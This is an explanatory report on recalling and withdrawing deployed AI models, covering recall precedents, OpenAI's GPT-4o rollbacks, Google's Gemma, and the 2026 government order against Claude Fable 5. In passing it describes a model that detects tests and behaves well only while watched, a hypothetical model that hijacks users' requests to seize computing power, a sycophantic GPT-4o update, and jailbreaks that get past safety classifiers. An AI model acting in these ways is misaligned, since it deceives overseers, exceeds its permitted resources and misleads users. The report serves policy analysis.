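# Recalling deployed AI models: precedents, political leverage and how AI companies respond

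## What it means to recall a deployed AI model

An AI model counts as deployed once people outside the company that developed it can use it. If such a model then turns out to be dangerous, can someone take it back? The company may decide to do so by itself, or a government may tell it to. Taking a deployed model out of use, wholly or in part, is a *withdrawal*, whoever decides on it. A *recall* is a withdrawal that a public authority orders or demands. (European Union law uses both words more narrowly: a recall there concerns products that users already have, a withdrawal products still in the supply chain.)

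The term "recall" comes from the trade in physical goods. A carmaker that recalls a car has to get it into a workshop. Most of the leading AI models never leave the servers they run on, so the company can recall one by no longer answering requests to it, and users don't have to send anything back.

Companies and governments test models before release to find dangers. A recall is a *backstop* for when earlier safeguards fail. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives two reasons to expect such failures. First, tests miss things, because the methods are young, a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can try out, and some hazards appear only when the model interacts with other systems or faces determined attackers. A model capable of deception might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.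 Second, a model can gain abilities after release as users find better ways to prompt it, connect it to other software, or build programs around it that let it pursue a goal over many steps, and tests before release cannot cover techniques that have not been invented yet.

The report is about what companies should do, but O'Brien and colleagues also pointed to an earlier discussion of recalls imposed from outside. At a US Senate hearing in July 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discussed the need for ways to recall dangerous models from the market.

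### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether a company can recall a model depends on where the model runs. A *hosted model* runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls. Users send requests to those servers and receive only the model's answers. The model's parameters, also called weights, stay on the servers. They are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds.

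A request to an AI model may pass through several companies, each of which can cut off access to a different group of users. Copilot, the coding assistant of the software platform GitHub, offers programmers a choice of models, including Anthropic's Claude models. GitHub's documentation lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as hosts for the Claude models. Anthropic can refuse requests for a model on its own servers, which removes the model from its own apps and from every outside product that connects to those servers. A cloud company can stop serving the model to its customers. GitHub can remove the model from Copilot's menu, which affects only Copilot's users. When a US government order led Anthropic to disable its model Claude Fable 5 for all customers in June 2026, GitHub (2026) suspended it throughout Copilot the same day and left the other Claude models running.

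Copies held by cloud companies make a recall a little more complicated. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, each developer's models sit in a separate account in each region. According to AWS's *Data protection* documentation, Amazon's staff own and operate these accounts, and the developers have no access to them. This keeps customers' data away from the developer. Presumably, it also means that a developer needs Amazon to act to remove a model from Bedrock, so a recall directed only at the developer depends on its agreements with its partners. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to write contracts that require any partner holding a model's weights to go along with a decision to restrict it.

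The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Copilot also offers a model of this kind, Kimi K2.7 Code from Moonshot AI. GitHub and Microsoft run it on servers in the United States, and no customer's prompts go to Moonshot. GitHub could remove the model from Copilot at any time, but Moonshot cannot turn off GitHub's copy or anyone else's.

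For this reason O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework, calling the restrictions they proposed "largely unenforceable" there. They did see a partial remedy in cloud companies, since running a large model for many users takes a great deal of computing power, which most operators rent. A cloud company could trace a harmful copy on its machines and shut it down, much as hosting companies take down websites that sell illegal drugs. But copies would have to be found one at a time, and those on private hardware would be out of reach. The developer of a hosted model can lose control of copies in the same way if someone steals the weights.

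### Measures short of shutdown

Turning a model off for everyone is the crudest way for its developer to restrict it after release. O'Brien and colleagues called the full range of these restrictions "deployment corrections" and sorted them into five kinds.

| Kind of correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups; keep access only for an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, of end users, or of applications built on the model |
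| Limits on capabilities | Filter out dangerous answers; reduce how much text the model can take in at once; stop customers from training it further; restrict how far it can act on its own |
| Limits on uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications; cut the model off from other software |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, with earlier versions if necessary; power off the servers; destroy the model; bar its return until independent reviewers approve |

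A developer can combine these. It might keep a model running for emergency services and power companies while everyone else goes back to an older version. But attackers could hack into the accounts of customers on an approved list. In an invented case in the report, attackers use a leaked model to break through the filters of a more capable hosted one. The developer considers leaving access open for trusted customers, but because of this risk it shuts the model down for everybody.

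Anthropic's restrictions on biology in Fable 5 are an example of a limit on capabilities. The company uses *safety classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. When a classifier flags a biology request, the system passes it to Opus 5, a model that is less capable in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, including many harmless ones about symptoms or lab results. In August 2026 it introduced a more precise classifier that, in its own tests, cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic made this change to a model already in use, after several weeks of work, and the same method can also tighten a restriction. An authority worried about one kind of misuse can therefore ask for a tighter restriction instead of a shutdown,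 provided that the classifier resists attempts to get past it.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards, for example by making a forbidden task look like an ordinary one. A universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one opens up only a single behaviour. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks and that someone will probably find universal ones in time. Anthropic was disputing a recall when it wrote this, so it had an interest in making narrow jailbreaks sound routine. But if the claim is right, a narrow jailbreak is little evidence that one model is more dangerous than its competitors. To compare them, we would also need to know what the jailbreak lets a user do and whether the user could do the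 same with another model.

O'Brien and colleagues doubted that companies would use these tools as often as they should. Pulling a model breaks the products other firms have built on it, hurts the developer's reputation and stops revenue. Customers who move to a competitor during the outage may not return, and the developer may be sued if its contracts do not reserve a right to withdraw the model. Their report suggests remedies for most of these problems, such as contract clauses, service credits, an older model as a substitute, and perhaps a mutual insurance pool like those shipowners use.

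Competition is harder to fix. A cautious company that withdraws a model bears all the losses, while a less cautious rival picks up its customers. The cautious company may also suspect that an open model will soon have the same dangerous ability, in which case the withdrawal would only briefly delay the danger. The report also warns that the option of recalling a model may lead companies in a hurry to play down risks before release and count on corrections afterwards, so that more dangerous models are released. It describes the evidence on this as mixed.

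When a public authority orders a recall, the company no longer has to choose between safety and its customers. But it is still at a competitive disadvantage unless the authority treats rival models with the same flaw in the same way.

### Five conditions for a working backstop

A recall can work as a backstop only if five conditions are met. Someone must detect the hazard. Someone must have the authority to order the model out of use and be willing to accept the consequences. The cut-off must be fast and must reach every copy. Later sections check precedents against these conditions, starting with recalls of cars and medical devices.

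Evidence of a hazard can come from the developer's logs, repeated tests of the released model, outside researchers, user complaints or newspaper stories. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up to the 2023 report, adds that a company needs continuous logging, and thresholds for acting on what the logs contain. If the thresholds are too sensitive, staff get used to false alarms and stop treating them as emergencies, but if they are too lax, a patient attacker can spread an operation over weeks so that no single step crosses them. Governments can also look for hazards. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this by testing AI models. CAISI cannot order a recall, so officials there who find a hazard have to persuade someone else to act.

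O'Brien and colleagues asked companies to write down in advance who may decide on a correction, but declined to say who it should be. They drew partly on the cord that Toyota installed along its production lines, which any worker could pull to stop the line. Spreading authority that widely makes timely action more likely, but also unjustified action. A government faces the same choice with more at stake, because its officials can take away a product that belongs to someone else. The officials need a legal power that covers the case, and the company needs to know what evidence would satisfy them.

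How quickly a model must be cut off depends on the hazard. In 2012 faulty software lost Knight Capital, a trading firm, $440 million in under an hour, too quickly for a committee to meet and prevent it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore wanted some shutdowns to be automatic, as they are in nuclear power stations. Their hypothetical example, in which everyone does their job, suggests how much can go wrong even then. At one in the morning, a model starts hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power for a task. Within the first hour about 15% of answers have nothing to do with what users asked, and over the next hour the share rises to about 30%. Only about a tenth of the bad answers reach a human who could mark them as unsatisfactory. The company has an automatic limit that suspends most customers' access once the rate of unsatisfactory answers reaches 3%. If that rate is a share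 of all answers, the limit cannot trip until the end of the second hour (a tenth of 30% is 3%), and only if every user who sees a bad answer reports it. By five the security staff have concluded only that somebody has hacked the system. Their team leader shuts the model down without waking the chief executive, partly because the cause is still unknown. Tests later show that the model itself was responsible.

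A recall also cannot undo some harms, however fast it is. If a model has already given someone the design of a dangerous pathogen, and that person has passed it on, a recall can prevent the model from giving more such answers but cannot stop that design from spreading.

Reaching every copy of a model is easiest when the model is hosted and only its developer runs it. It gets harder with each cloud partner and each business that holds its own copy, and becomes impossible once the weights are public. Earlier versions matter too, because they may share the flaw. In the same example, the company does not replace the model it shut down with an older one until it knows whether the older one would do the same thing.

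Recalling a model tends to be more disruptive the longer it has been in use. Few people depend on it in the first days after release, but a year later it may be part of hospital software or a bank's systems. O'Brien and colleagues warned that in some industries a sudden shutdown could itself cause deaths. They expected customers, shareholders and possibly regulators to resist a recall more as this dependence grew. An authority can reduce the disruption by accepting a partial withdrawal, or by requiring critical users to keep a substitute ready (an older model, ordinary software, or human staff). But somebody has to arrange the substitutes before an emergency, when a recall seems unlikely and preparing for one seems like a waste of money.

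## Recalls before 2026: cars, medical devices and the first AI withdrawals

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the US government can require manufacturers to recall vehicles with dangerous defects. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and its predecessor managed recalls of more than 766 million vehicles between 1966 and 2019. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has comparable powers over medical devices, many of which now contain AI. But the first officials who wanted a chatbot taken offline had to use laws written for other purposes.

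### How a vehicle recall runs

Manufacturers start most vehicle recalls after finding a fault through their own tests, inspections or customer reports. They usually decide on a recall before NHTSA is involved, according to the agency's booklet for vehicle owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*.

NHTSA looks for faults that manufacturers miss or don't disclose. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), its defects office has a staff of just over 90 and receives more than 6,000 complaints a month from the public. Manufacturers must also send NHTSA quarterly reports on deaths, injuries, property damage and warranty claims, and monthly copies of what they have told dealers and owners about faults. If they recall a similar car abroad, they must tell NHTSA within five working days. Employees can report defects confidentially,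 and the law forbids their employer to punish them for it.

Investigators rank each suspected fault on a grid by how severe its consequences would be and how often it has occurred. In the agency's generic version of the grid, a fault that gives the driver no warning and could kill enters the red zone at the second-lowest of five frequency levels. A fault that causes only minor injuries never gets beyond yellow, however common it is. No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation.

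If a fault ranks high enough, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation and demands technical documents from the manufacturer. It may then begin an engineering analysis, in which it runs its own tests and sometimes uses data from rival carmakers. The agency tries to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, though it can shorten the process when a risk is severe. If the evidence points to a dangerous defect and the manufacturer has not acted, NHTSA may present the case to a panel of its experts and then send a letter requesting a recall.

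If the manufacturer refuses to issue a recall, NHTSA has to follow the procedure in the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*. It makes an initial decision that the defect exists, gives the manufacturer the information behind the decision, and publishes a notice. The manufacturer and anyone else with an interest in the matter can then argue that there is no defect or that it does not affect safety. NHTSA must hear them before it can make a final decision and order the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the defect. The manufacturer may still challenge the order in a federal court, where NHTSA must prove that the defect creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one, but not that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

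NHTSA seldom needs to go this far. In 2019 it processed 966 recalls but opened only 88 formal investigations. In most of the other cases, the manufacturer acted by itself or after informal talks with the agency. People call these recalls voluntary because nobody has ordered them, but a manufacturer that learns of a safety defect is legally required to report and remedy it. It must file the report within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about the defect. When a manufacturer recalls a vehicle at NHTSA's urging during or after an investigation, the agency calls this an "influenced recall".

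Both sides have reasons to settle at this stage. Settling spares NHTSA a court case it might lose, and it spares the manufacturer a published finding against it and a dispute over whether it reported the defect too late. If the manufacturer fights the order in court, it may also have to write to its customers to say that the government considers their cars unsafe.

After filing its report, the manufacturer has 60 days to notify owners, and it must repair the car, replace it or refund the owner at no charge. But no law requires owners to bring their cars in, so NHTSA collects completion rates for at least six quarters and presses manufacturers to improve them. Vehicle recalls are strong on detection and legal authority, but they can be slow and never reach every car.

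### Tesla and Cruise

A carmaker that can fix a dangerous fault over the internet, without owners visiting a workshop, must still file a recall. NHTSA applies the same rule to dangerous faults whether they are "mechanical, electrical, or governed by software" (*Vehicle safety issue we want to hear from you*).

In January 2023 NHTSA asked Tesla to recall about 363,000 cars that had a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. The software could roll through stop signs or go straight from a turn-only lane. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but filed a recall in February and sent out a software update. That December it recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because its Autosteer feature did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla again disagreed with the agency but sent out an update that gave drivers more warnings.

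Tesla could deliver its fix by download, but NHTSA had been investigating Autosteer and related features since August 2021. In April 2024 the agency opened another investigation into whether the fix worked, because updated cars had continued to crash. Drivers could also switch off part of the fix. Being able to update the software quickly therefore did little to speed up the decision to update it, and did not guarantee that the update would work.

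California acted much faster against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video where the taxi dragged her, which Cruise disputed. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless trips nationwide, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars. It never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

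California acted faster against Cruise than NHTSA did against Tesla, largely because Cruise needed a state permit to carry passengers without a driver. California could take the permit away within weeks of a single accident, and Cruise then had to show why it should get it back. Tesla could sell its software without prior approval, so NHTSA had to build a case against it.

### Medical devices with AI

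The FDA also leaves the first step to the manufacturer. A company that learns of a dangerous device corrects or removes it and reports this to the FDA. The agency then reviews the company's plan, assesses the hazard and, if appropriate, assigns the recall to one of three classes, according to a summary in the files of the Maine Legislature. A recalled device can stay in the hospital. Examples of recalls in FDA training slides include repairing an MRI scanner on site, adding to a label, and monitoring a patient with an implant more closely.

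The FDA can order a company to recall a device that endangers health if the company fails to do so itself, but FDA's *Recalls Corrections and Removals Devices* describes such cases as rare. Under FDA's *21 CFR Part 810*, the regulation on mandatory recalls, the agency can first order the company to stop distributing the device and warn its users, but can order the recall itself only after a hearing. This lets the FDA limit the harm while the two sides are still arguing about the evidence, whereas with cars, NHTSA has to hear the manufacturer first.

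Two groups of researchers have counted how often companies recall AI-enabled medical devices, which range from software for reading scans to implants. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied all 903 devices on the FDA's list with authorisation dates between November 1995 and August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation.

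Ren and colleagues examined whether devices without a clinical performance study, a test of how the device works in medical practice, had a higher risk of recall. They took the devices' characteristics from FDA documents. Reports of problems came from an FDA database and from safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries. Using a statistical model of the time to recall, they estimated how much each of more than 30 characteristics mattered.

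| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical device without reported problems (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

In the raw figures, devices without a study are three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. The gap is much smaller in the model, partly because the model adjusts for other characteristics and partly because it deliberately shrinks weak associations towards zero. The intervals overlap almost completely. The paper's main finding concerns devices for which information was missing. Their hazard of recall was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true effect could be nil. Ren and colleagues treated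 an association as evidence if it had at least an 80% probability of pointing in the stated direction, which is a lenient standard with only 43 recalls in the data.

An earlier study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer link. It matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Of the recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which does not require prospective tests on people. This pattern would be expected if patients and doctors were finding faults that more testing could have caught, but the study cannot show that the missing tests caused the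 recalls. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

How people found the faults matters more for a recall of an AI model. Ren and colleagues found no matching problem report in either of their sources for 22 of the 43 recalled devices in their sample. They searched by product and company name and may have missed some reports, but in many of these cases the manufacturer probably knew about a fault that was not in the public databases. Among the recalled devices that did have reports, the most common kind concerned usage, meaning that people had not used the product as the manufacturer expected, and general-purpose models are especially exposed to this problem.

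The clearest association in the study was between recalls and hardware. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of those that were software alone. Software alone may be safer, but companies can also correct it with updates that they never label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues had to leave such updates out of their count. The same problem would affect any count of AI model recalls, because developers change hosted models all the time.

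More careful review before approval may not make recalls unnecessary. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a study of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the previous decade. More than a third of them had serious recalls, and the researchers found few characteristics that consistently predicted these recalls.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

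An early withdrawal of a language model involved no authority. On 15 November 2022 Meta launched Galactica, a model trained on 48 million pieces of scientific text and meant to help researchers. Users soon got it to write an encyclopedia article about bears in space and believable references to papers that did not exist. Scientists protested, and after three days Meta took the public demonstration offline but left the model's parameters available to researchers.

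Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, was the first government body to act against well-known chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered the company behind Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy, mainly because of risks to children. On 20 March a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details to other users. Ten days later the Garante's president signed an urgent order against ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, without waiting for the authority's full board.

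The order applied the European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, and temporarily limited the processing of personal data from people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also criticised false statements about real people in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of any check on users' ages. OpenAI had 20 days to respond and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. OpenAI could hardly run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italian users' data, so it blocked access from the country on 31 March, although the Garante had not ordered it to switch off a model.

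On 11 April the Garante set conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about its use of data, base its training on consent or a "legitimate interest", and let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data. It also had to ask users' ages immediately and introduce a proper age check by the end of September. OpenAI met the conditions due in April, and ChatGPT came back on 28 April, four weeks after the block. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the same matters, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

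Italy caused the suspension of an AI model more than three years before the US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The Italian order concerned personal data and did not address whether the underlying model was dangerous. It affected only one country, where people could get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be somewhere else. Microsoft's Bing, whose chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, stayed available in Italy throughout. None of the earlier cases described here involved a government order that led a developer to disable a named model for all its customers worldwide, as happened in 2026.

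Italy's case went well by the standards of a recall. The Garante could act within days because it already had the power to impose temporary limits, and OpenAI knew which changes would end the block. The Garante had less success with the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it asked DeepSeek how its chatbot used personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. But DeepSeek's model was open-weight, so the order could not affect every copy.

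### Orders to delete a model

Italy allowed ChatGPT to return, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has required some companies to destroy their models. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations" derived from them. Similar orders followed against Everalbum (2021), Weight Watchers (2022), Ring and Edmodo (2023), and Rite Aid and Avast (2024). None of these orders concerned a leading language model, and most were settlements that the companies formally agreed to, much as carmakers agree to recalls.

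The usual argument for deletion is that a company should not profit from a model trained on data it had no right to use. Deletion also spares regulators from having to put a price on lost privacy, which is hard to do. In September 2025, Margot Kaminski's review in the online law journal Jotwell covered two articles by legal scholars who saw problems with deletion.

Daniel Wilf-Townsend is concerned that deleting a whole model can be disproportionate. He describes the FTC as having followed a rule of "no bad bytes", under which the model must be deleted if any of its training data was unlawful. For a large language model, the unlawful data may be a tiny share of the total and contribute almost nothing to what the model can do, while millions of people rely on it. He proposes that an authority first ask how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. Even if little of it does, deletion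 may be justified, depending on how culpable the company was, who would bear the hardship, and whether something milder would work. Milder options include filtering the model's answers, training it further, and "unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular data. In her Jotwell review, Kaminski objects that valuing the data would bring back the difficulty that made deletion attractive.

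Christina Lee argues that the FTC has been using two different remedies under one name. Sometimes it orders deletion because of where the data came from. With the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, it also objected to how the company had used facial recognition on its customers. Lee considers this closer to a product recall, because it responds to harm from the product in use, regardless of the product's origins. A recall in this sense requires a pattern of hazardous defects but not proof of bad intent. Regulators in other fields can also choose how severe a recall should be, from a warning label or a small repair to a halt in production with refunds.

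Lee's main worry about deletion is that it may harm the wrong people. Several companies may have helped build an AI system, and many others may have built products on the same model. Destroying the model could ruin a business that did nothing wrong while barely affecting the company responsible for the harm. She accepts that a severe offence or a very large potential harm could justify this, but expects such cases to be uncommon. The objection also applies to recalls, though less strongly, because a company can restore a suspended model.

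Kaminski thinks both articles pay too little attention to a change in the FTC's powers. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away one of the agency's ways of recovering money from companies, and the FTC then used deletion more and more often, perhaps to replace the power it had lost. If so, the FTC chose its remedy partly based on which legal powers it still had, as Italy did when it used data-protection law.

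### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

In 2025 OpenAI twice withdrew a model version without being ordered to. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged rash decisions. Users noticed at once and posted examples online. On the night of 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

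OpenAI then published an unusually frank account of why it had missed the problem. Its automated tests had looked good, and users who tried the update in a comparison seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update. It had no test for flattery. It promised to treat problems of this kind as grounds for stopping a release in future. The episode is good evidence that a developer can replace a hosted model within days, and that tests before release can miss something users see almost immediately. But flattery is easy to see, and users would be much less likely to notice or report that a model had begun to help with a cyberattack.

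The second withdrawal, which was unrelated to safety, came when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Outside developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to its manner and said that losing it felt like losing a friend. The next day Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that paying subscribers would get it back, and within days they did. OpenAI promised to give notice before removing it again. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day.

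Few people minded losing an update that was three days old. By August, GPT-4o had been available for well over a year, and OpenAI reversed its withdrawal almost immediately after users objected, even though it was offering a newer model as a substitute. The contrast fits O'Brien and colleagues' expectation that customers will resist a withdrawal more the longer they have depended on a model. The GPT-4o case is weak evidence about safety recalls, since OpenAI had not told users that the model was dangerous. But users' wish to keep a model does not show that it is safe. Later that month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o.

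### A senator's letter and Gemma

Gemma is a family of small open-weight models from Google for software developers. In late October 2025 anyone could try it in AI Studio, Google's website for testing models. Someone asked it whether Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had ever been accused of rape. The model made up an accusation by a state trooper and linked to news articles that did not support it. On 30 October Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling this defamation. She demanded an explanation within a week and told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it.

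Within two days, Google announced that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio. It said it had never intended the model to answer factual questions from the general public, and that developers could still use it through Google's API. Google gave no date for returning the model to AI Studio.

A single senator cannot order a product off the market, and Blackburn did not claim that power. When officials pressure a private company through requests or threats, without a formal order, it is called *jawboning*. The day before she sent her letter, Blackburn raised similar complaints with a Google executive at a Senate hearing on the previous administration's jawboning of technology companies. The letter may not have been Google's only reason to act, since a week earlier the activist Robby Starbuck had sued the company for defamation over other false answers.

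The Gemma case moved far faster than a vehicle recall, but it had almost none of the procedure. Nobody had to establish how often the fault occurred, or whether Gemma was worse than its competitors, which also made up facts about real people. Google had no formal finding to challenge and no list of conditions to meet. Italy's Garante had also acted within days, but it had published its reasons and told OpenAI how to restore ChatGPT. Google's response made Gemma harder for casual users to reach but did not fix the fault, and anyone who had downloaded the model could still ask it about the senator.

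## June 2026: how a company's report took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and disabled it on the evening of Friday 12 June, after an order from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's public statements and a programmer's log establish when the launch, the order and the shutdown happened. Most of what we know about the time in between comes from people close to the government, Anthropic or Amazon who spoke to reporters anonymously. They largely agree on what happened but disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order.

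Anthropic and the Trump administration had been in dispute for months. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models because Anthropic would not drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given a US company, and Anthropic challenged it in court. Relations seemed to improve in April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic at first gave it to only 12 American companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, so they could fix their software before hackers found the flaws. About 40 more US companies joined this programme, Project Glasswing, and the government then approved a list of 111 further organisations,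 many of them abroad. But Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic cut it off at the government's request. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that other news outlets identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

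### Amazon's warning

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards.

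The government knew that Fable 5 was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials the date several times and they had not objected. Anthropic later said the government had explicitly approved the launch. Officials complained that Anthropic had not followed an executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary government testing of advanced models. But the order gave officials 60 days to decide which models needed extra scrutiny, so a week later there was hardly any procedure to follow.

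Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to provide information that its safeguards should have blocked. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. It is unclear exactly when, but Anthropic had at most about two days to respond before the government heard about it. It is also unclear why Amazon ran the tests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report in which an unnamed source said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was answering a request when it reported the jailbreak.

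On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials what his researchers had found, during a previously scheduled call about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos, largely because of the threat cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to him the same day. He described the jailbreak but said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

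This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon, who had some reason to make the warning look casual. Axios' sources described a more deliberate warning, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak. Both versions may be true, since there was probably more than one call.

Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied any of this. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. The Reuters story that The Straits Times ran as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* relied on a single source for Jassy's involvement, but later on-the-record statements support the main point. On 30 June Anthropic named Amazon's researchers as the source of the report that led to the order. Business Pundit's *Last week Anthropic was a national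 security threat* quotes Trump as saying, in an interview a week after the shutdown, that "a competitor and a part owner" had turned Anthropic in.

At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Axios did not name them or describe what they had found, so we cannot tell whether they had their own evidence or were repeating Amazon's. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, called a meeting of White House officials in response to the warnings, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

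### Friday 12 June

Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, one of them told Axios. That morning they also asked the company to send technical experts to Washington.

According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. By this account, the deadline passed at 2:30pm with both models still running, and the formal order came almost three hours later. The Decoder instead writes that the 90 minutes began when the order arrived. In that case, Anthropic would have missed a legally binding deadline by about three hours, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's later remark that it had responded "very quickly". The Anthropic source's timing is more likely to be correct, because Herrera and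 Nolan also put the ultimatum before the order.

During the afternoon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues argued with officials by phone, saying that the jailbreak was simple and did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that people could get the same results from other models. According to officials who spoke to Politico, Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

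Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm in a letter to Amodei from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required the company to get a licence before making either model available to foreigners. Lutnick warned that the company could face civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

Anthropic objected the same evening that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Reuters later saw a copy, in which Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The two accounts are compatible, because a letter can give a general reason for concern without specific details or evidence.

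Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through a formal interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Other parts of the government were involved informally. Two White House officials told the Washington Post that officials had decided to ask Trump himself to authorise the controls. The Post's story, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, also reports that officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency had wanted export controls since the quarrel over the telecommunications company, while others in the administration had urged caution.

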